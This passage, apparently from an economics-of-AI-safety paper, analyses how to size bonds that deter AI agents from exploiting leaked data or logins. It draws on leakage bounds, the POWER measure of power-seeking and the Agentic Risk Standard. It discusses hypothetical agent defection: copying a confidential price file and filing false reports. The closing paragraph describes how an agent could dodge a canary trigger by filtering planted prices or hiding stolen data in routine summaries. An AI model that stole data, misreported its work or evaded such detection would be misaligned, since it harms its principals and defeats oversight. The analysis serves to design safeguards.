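The same proportional increase in an adversary's chance of success can be worth very different sums. In another example from Alvim and colleagues, a system stores passwords for 1,000 users, each with 1,024 equally likely values, and leaks the password of one user chosen at random. An adversary who needs all 1,000 passwords becomes 1,024 times as likely to guess them, but is still practically certain to fail. For an adversary who needs only one password, from any user, the same 1,024-fold increase raises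 the chance of success from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. If success earns $10 million in either case, the leak is worth practically nothing to the first adversary and about $9.99 million to the second.

Whoever sets the bond has to assume the worse case. Suppose no use of the leak can earn more than M, and let V₀ and V₁ be the adversary's expected gain before and after it. Then:

V₀ ≥ V₁ / 2ᵇ, which is the theorem rearranged, so

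V₁ − V₀ ≤ V₁(1 − 2⁻ᵇ) ≤ M(1 − 2⁻ᵇ), because V₁ can't exceed M.

Alvim and colleagues don't state this inequality, but it follows directly from the theorem. With M at $10 million and the usual detection probability of 0.8, it gives:

| Capacity of the leak | Largest added gain | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | $0.67 million | $0.84 million |
| 1 bit | $5 million | $6.25 million |
| 3 bits | $8.75 million | $10.94 million |
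| 10 bits | $9.99 million | $12.49 million |

A leak of a few bits can be worth millions of dollars. Suppose a safe holds $10 million, has eight equally likely combinations, and jams after one wrong attempt. The safe is worth $1.25 million on average to a thief who has to guess and $10 million to a thief who has the combination, so leaking the three bits that identify the combination is worth $8.75 million.

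So a bond can be set without knowing how the adversary will use the leak, as long as M is known. Once the leak exceeds a few bits, the size of the bond depends almost entirely on M. Cutting a leak from ten bits to three lowers the bond by about an eighth, while halving M halves it.

The manufacturer can't find M in its own ledger. The agent's $200,000 payment limit caps what it can steal in cash, but not what the vendor could earn by bidding for other firms' contracts. M has to cover every use of the data, by the vendor and by anyone it sells a copy to, as well as any correlated secret the data helps to guess. Sometimes a technical limit determines M. For example, if the leak is a password to an account with a $100,000 withdrawal cap, and nobody has reused that password elsewhere, M is $100,000. For the price file, someone would have to estimate the size of the markets in which those prices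 matter.

Some published limits resemble M but cap a different quantity. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes sorting AI agents into tiers by how well they follow rules and resist manipulation under hostile testing. Each tier has a budget ceiling, and Baxi proves that an agent's economic exposure never exceeds it. But Baxi defines exposure as the sum of the penalties written into the agent's current contracts, which the rules already cap at the ceiling. A contract that gives access to the price file and carries a $5,000 penalty adds $5,000 to that sum, even if the vendor could earn $90,000 from the file.

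Leaks that build up slowly can also look safer than they are. Mestel shows that in noise-free systems with a finite number of internal states, capacity grows either in proportion to running time or only with its logarithm, and treats logarithmic growth as safe. That view is reasonable for a long cryptographic key, because a negligible chance of guessing it stays negligible when multiplied by a few thousand, but not for a secret with few possible values. If the capacity after n steps is log₂ n bits, then after 100 steps the largest factor is 100 and the largest added gain is already 99% of M.

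### When a wrong guess costs something

The theorem fails if some entries in the table are negative. One of the vendor's options was to prepare for work as a subcontractor, which earned $300,000 if the sealed price was low and lost $400,000 if it was high. Suppose this is the vendor's only option besides doing nothing. Without the leak, the vendor does nothing and its expected gain is zero. A leak of a single bit raises its expected gain to $150,000, which is not a multiple of zero by any factor.

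The limit in money needs only a small change when some entries are negative. Alvim and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every entry leaves the difference between V₁ and V₀ unchanged. If the worst possible outcome is a loss of L, adding L to every entry removes the negative ones and raises the largest to M + L. The added gain is then at most (M + L)(1 − 2⁻ᵇ), or $350,000 for the subcontracting plan. If the adversary is free to do nothing, the added gain also can't exceed M, which lowers the limit to $300,000. A bond set at either limit would be at least twice as large as necessary, because the limits are calculated without knowing the vendor's options.

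Not knowing the vendor's beliefs can be even more expensive. Suppose a leaked report predicts whether a supplier will fail, with the same error rates as the cancer test, and nobody can earn more than $10 million from it. The conversion above limits the added gain to $4.54 million. When the adversary's beliefs are known, a method from Alvim and colleagues gives a tighter limit by averaging how far each possible output would shift those beliefs. An adversary that puts the chance of failure at 1 in 125 can gain at most about $132,000. One that puts it at 50% can gain up to $4.15 million, the most for any belief. A manufacturer that doesn't know what the vendor believes therefore has to set the bond for the highest figure, which may make it about 30 times as large as necessary.

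### Access and possible goals

There is no comparable limit for access, because a login lets its holder act as well as learn. The nearest thing is a measure called POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021). It is roughly the average, over many possible goals, of the best that an agent could achieve from its current position. In symbols,

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

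Here s is the current state, and R(s) is the reward for being in that state under a given goal. V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward that an agent with that goal can get from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over goals drawn from a chosen distribution, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per period.

Suppose the purchasing agent will settle permanently in one of three states: outside the manufacturer's systems, inside the ordering system or inside the payment system. Each goal gives each state a value between 0 and 1, drawn independently, with all values equally likely. The best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so:

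| States the agent can choose between | POWER |
|---|---|
| Outside only | 1/2 |
| Outside or ordering system | 2/3 |
| All three | 3/4 |

These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. If every goal gives the payment system a value of 1 and everything else 0, the three rows become 0, 0 and 1. If every goal ranks staying outside highest, the logins add nothing. The numbers also depend on how someone divides up the states. Describing the ordering system as ten states, one for each supplier, raises the middle row from 2/3 to 11/12 without changing what the login does.

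Regardless of any of this, a login that reaches everything another login reaches, and more, has at least as much POWER. Like Blackwell's ranking of data, this ranking is partial, and it can't rank most pairs of logins.

*Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, questions how much follows from averaging over goals. It examines the claim that agents with very different goals would all want the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to prefer choices that leave more choices open later, but he finds no such tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that the argument for expecting catastrophe from advanced AI gets weak support at best. This suggests that an agent has some reason to keep a login, because it leaves more options open, but not that a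 given agent would take risks to keep it. Gallow's analysis also assumes random goals, and training doesn't pick an agent's goals at random.

POWER also has no fixed dollar value, and its scale runs from 0 to 1 only because the example's goals do. Even if someone decided that the whole scale was worth $10 million, the average gain would be the wrong basis for a bond, because a manufacturer has to deter one agent without knowing which goal it has. The ordering login raises POWER by 1/6, or about $1.67 million, which would put the bond at about $2.08 million if the detection probability is 0.8. But about 35% of the goals in the example give the agent more than $1.67 million from the login, and an agent with one of those goals would still defect.

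### Charging for the loss instead

Basing the bond on the principal's loss avoids having to value the agent's gain. When the loss is much larger than the gain, small errors are also less likely to leave the bond too low to deter defection than if it were based on the gain, which is why Polinsky and Shavell prefer penalties based on harm.

The price file alone is worth $90,000 to the vendor, and its loss would cost the manufacturer $300,000. A bond based on the gain has to exceed $112,500. If the manufacturer estimates the gain at $89,000, it asks for only $111,250. The vendor then makes $1,000 by copying the file, and the manufacturer loses $300,000. A bond based on the loss is $375,000, and copying the file would remain unprofitable even if the manufacturer underestimated the loss by almost 70%.

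A fair objection is that the estimate of the gain can be adjusted before it is used, and that adding 20% would also cover small errors. Basing the bond on the loss adds a margin too, but nobody chose its size, which is 233% for the price file.

Other gains are larger than the manufacturer's loss. The false report to the purchasing group was worth $2 million to the vendor, but it might cost the manufacturer nothing, and a bond based on the loss would then be zero. The manufacturer could base the bond on the larger of the estimated gain and the estimated loss, but it would still have to estimate the gain.

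Counting everyone's losses makes this less common. The vendor's $90,000 is a share of what a rival manufacturer saves on parts, and suppliers receive one dollar less for every dollar the rival saves. The suppliers therefore lose at least $90,000 between them, even if the manufacturer loses nothing. A gain that comes entirely from other people can't exceed their combined loss. But the manufacturer doesn't know what its suppliers would lose, and it has little reason to demand a bond on their behalf. An ordinary bond wouldn't pay them anything either, just as it wouldn't have paid Hugging Face.

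The case for using the loss also weakens when the loss is as uncertain as the gain. Suppose either estimate is equally likely to be a tenth of the true figure, correct, or ten times too high:

| Basis of the bond | Estimate far too low | Estimate correct | Estimate far too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's gain | $11,250 | $112,500 | $1.125 million |
| Manufacturer's loss | $37,500 | $375,000 | $3.75 million |

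Both bonds fail in the first column. In the second, the loss-based bond deters the theft comfortably, while the gain-based one only makes the vendor break even. In the third, the loss-based bond ties up more than three times as much money as the gain-based one for no extra deterrence. Errors this large seem quite possible for personal data. Hua and colleagues list privacy harm, along with defamation and biased outputs, among the failures that have no agreed monetary measure.

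Oversized bonds can also drive out honest operators before dishonest ones. Suppose locking up money costs 10% a year, and the true chance of proving that somebody copied the file is only 0.1. With a bond of $375,000, a vendor that plans to copy the file pays $37,500 to lock up the money and expects to lose another $37,500 to slashing. The file is worth $90,000 to it, so it still comes out $15,000 ahead before counting its fee. An honest vendor pays the same $37,500 to lock up the money and must cover it from its fee alone. If the contract brings in $30,000 a year after other costs, the honest vendor leaves while the dishonest one still has a reason to stay. A bond of ten times the gain would deter the theft but cost an honest vendor $90,000 a year.

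### What the Agentic Risk Standard covers

The Agentic Risk Standard, by Hua and colleagues, avoids most of these valuations by limiting what it protects. It classes a job as fund-involving if the agent needs the user's money, or authority over it, before anyone can check the result, as in currency exchange and trading. Other jobs, such as making slide decks, music or reports, are fee-only. In a fee-only job, a neutral escrow account holds the agent's fee until an evaluator approves the work, and the user gets the fee back if the work fails.

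The paper's collateral requirement is less strict than Lichtenberg's description of it, in which providers must post collateral before they can touch a user's money. Underwriting is optional in the paper, and the provider posts a bond only if the underwriter asks for one. If the provider refuses, the user can override the refusal and release the money without cover.

The standard doesn't cover data that a user exposes in an ordinary service. The bond and the underwriter belong to the part of the process that handles the user's funds, which a fee-only job skips. If the agent copies a confidential file while making a good slide deck, the evaluator approves the deck and the agent collects its fee. The user could get back at most the fee, which is $2 in the paper's running example.

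Tax filing shows how narrow the fee-only category is. Hua and colleagues include it because, they argue, the user can lose no more than the service fee. But their introduction lists penalties, audits and legal disputes among the possible results of a bad filing. An agent that files taxes would normally also see the user's income, address and bank details.

The parties could try to cover data in their agreement, since the standard lets them define failure. Hua and colleagues count leaked credentials "with directly measurable impact" among the failures that translate naturally into money. They leave most other harms from exposed data to future research, and someone would still have to extend the bond to jobs that involve no funds.

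For jobs that do involve funds, the simulation by Hua and colleagues gives some idea of how a bond might be sized. The underwriter requires a bond equal to a share of the money at stake. That share rises with the estimated chance of failure but always stays below 100%. Under one of the tested settings, a job with a 15% chance of failure requires about 38%, which for the purchasing agent's $200,000 would be a bond of about $75,500. With a detection probability of 0.8, the expected loss from stealing the money would be about $60,000, less than a third of the gain. Even a bond for the full amount would be too small, because it would have to exceed $250,000 to deter the theft. Hua and colleagues present these as simple rules for testing the design and say that they did not try to match real markets.

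The simulation also can't show whether bonds deter anyone, because each job has a fixed chance of failure whatever the size of the bond. Bonds reduce failures in the simulation only because some providers refuse to post them and some of those jobs are called off. Hua and colleagues assume that 90% of providers will post a very small bond, that 10% will post one equal to the money at stake (full collateral), and that users override half of the refusals. Then, out of every 100 jobs for which the underwriter asks for full collateral, 10 go ahead with a bond, 45 go ahead without one and 45 are called off. For very small bonds the figures are 90, 5 and 5. The percentages are invented, but wherever users can waive the bond, asking for a larger one may leave more jobs with no bond at all.

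### Bonds that pay on a pre-defined event

A contract can also specify an event that makes whoever posted the bond forfeit a fixed sum. Nobody then has to prove what the defector gained or what the victim lost.

Insurers already use a version of this for natural disasters by selling catastrophe bonds to investors. The investors' money sits in a protected account for a few years. If a hurricane above an agreed strength hits, the money pays claims. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest. An AI company could sell similar bonds against harm by its agents, with the money going to the victims.

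Such a bond would work well for compensation, and could pay people outside the contract. It would be weaker at deterrence, because investors lose the money if the event happens, and the risk affects the company only through the interest it pays. Suppose investors put up $10 million and think the event has a 2% chance of happening each year. They will want about $200,000 a year on top of normal interest. A company that convinces them the chance is only 1% saves $100,000 a year, so it has a reason to take precautions that investors can see. It has much less reason to take precautions they can't see, or to keep up any precautions once it has sold the bonds.

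An operator's own bond can also be tied to a pre-defined event, in which case the operator bears the loss. The manufacturer could plant an invented price in its file and agree with the vendor that the bond is forfeit if that price turns up in anyone else's negotiations. This might raise the chance of catching misuse that would otherwise leave no trace.

An event can also happen without any misconduct. A hacker might steal the file from the manufacturer itself, and the planted price would surface just the same. If f is the chance of such a false alarm when the agent is honest, and p is the chance of the event when it defects, then defecting raises the expected loss by only (p − f)S. The bond has to exceed

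G/(p − f).

With a gain of $90,000 and p at 0.1, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 raises the minimum bond from $900,000 to $1.125 million. An honest vendor would then expect to lose $22,500 to false alarms, and would presumably add that to its price.

Naming an event settles when the vendor forfeits the bond, but someone still has to choose the amount, and the formula still contains G. If the bond is smaller than the gain requires, the vendor can treat the forfeit as a fee for using the file. A bond far above any plausible loss may run into the legal limits on penalty clauses that Dickens and colleagues describe.

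Catastrophe bonds work partly because the agreed trigger has no effect on how strong a hurricane gets, but an agent that knows the terms of its bond can act to avoid the trigger. If the trigger is a planted price appearing in a negotiation, the agent can check each price against old invoices and use only those that match. If the trigger is a file leaving the manufacturer's network, the agent can put what it learned into a summary that looks like ordinary work. Keeping the trigger secret from the agent would help, but the operator has to agree to the terms, and in the purchasing example the operator would gain from the defection.
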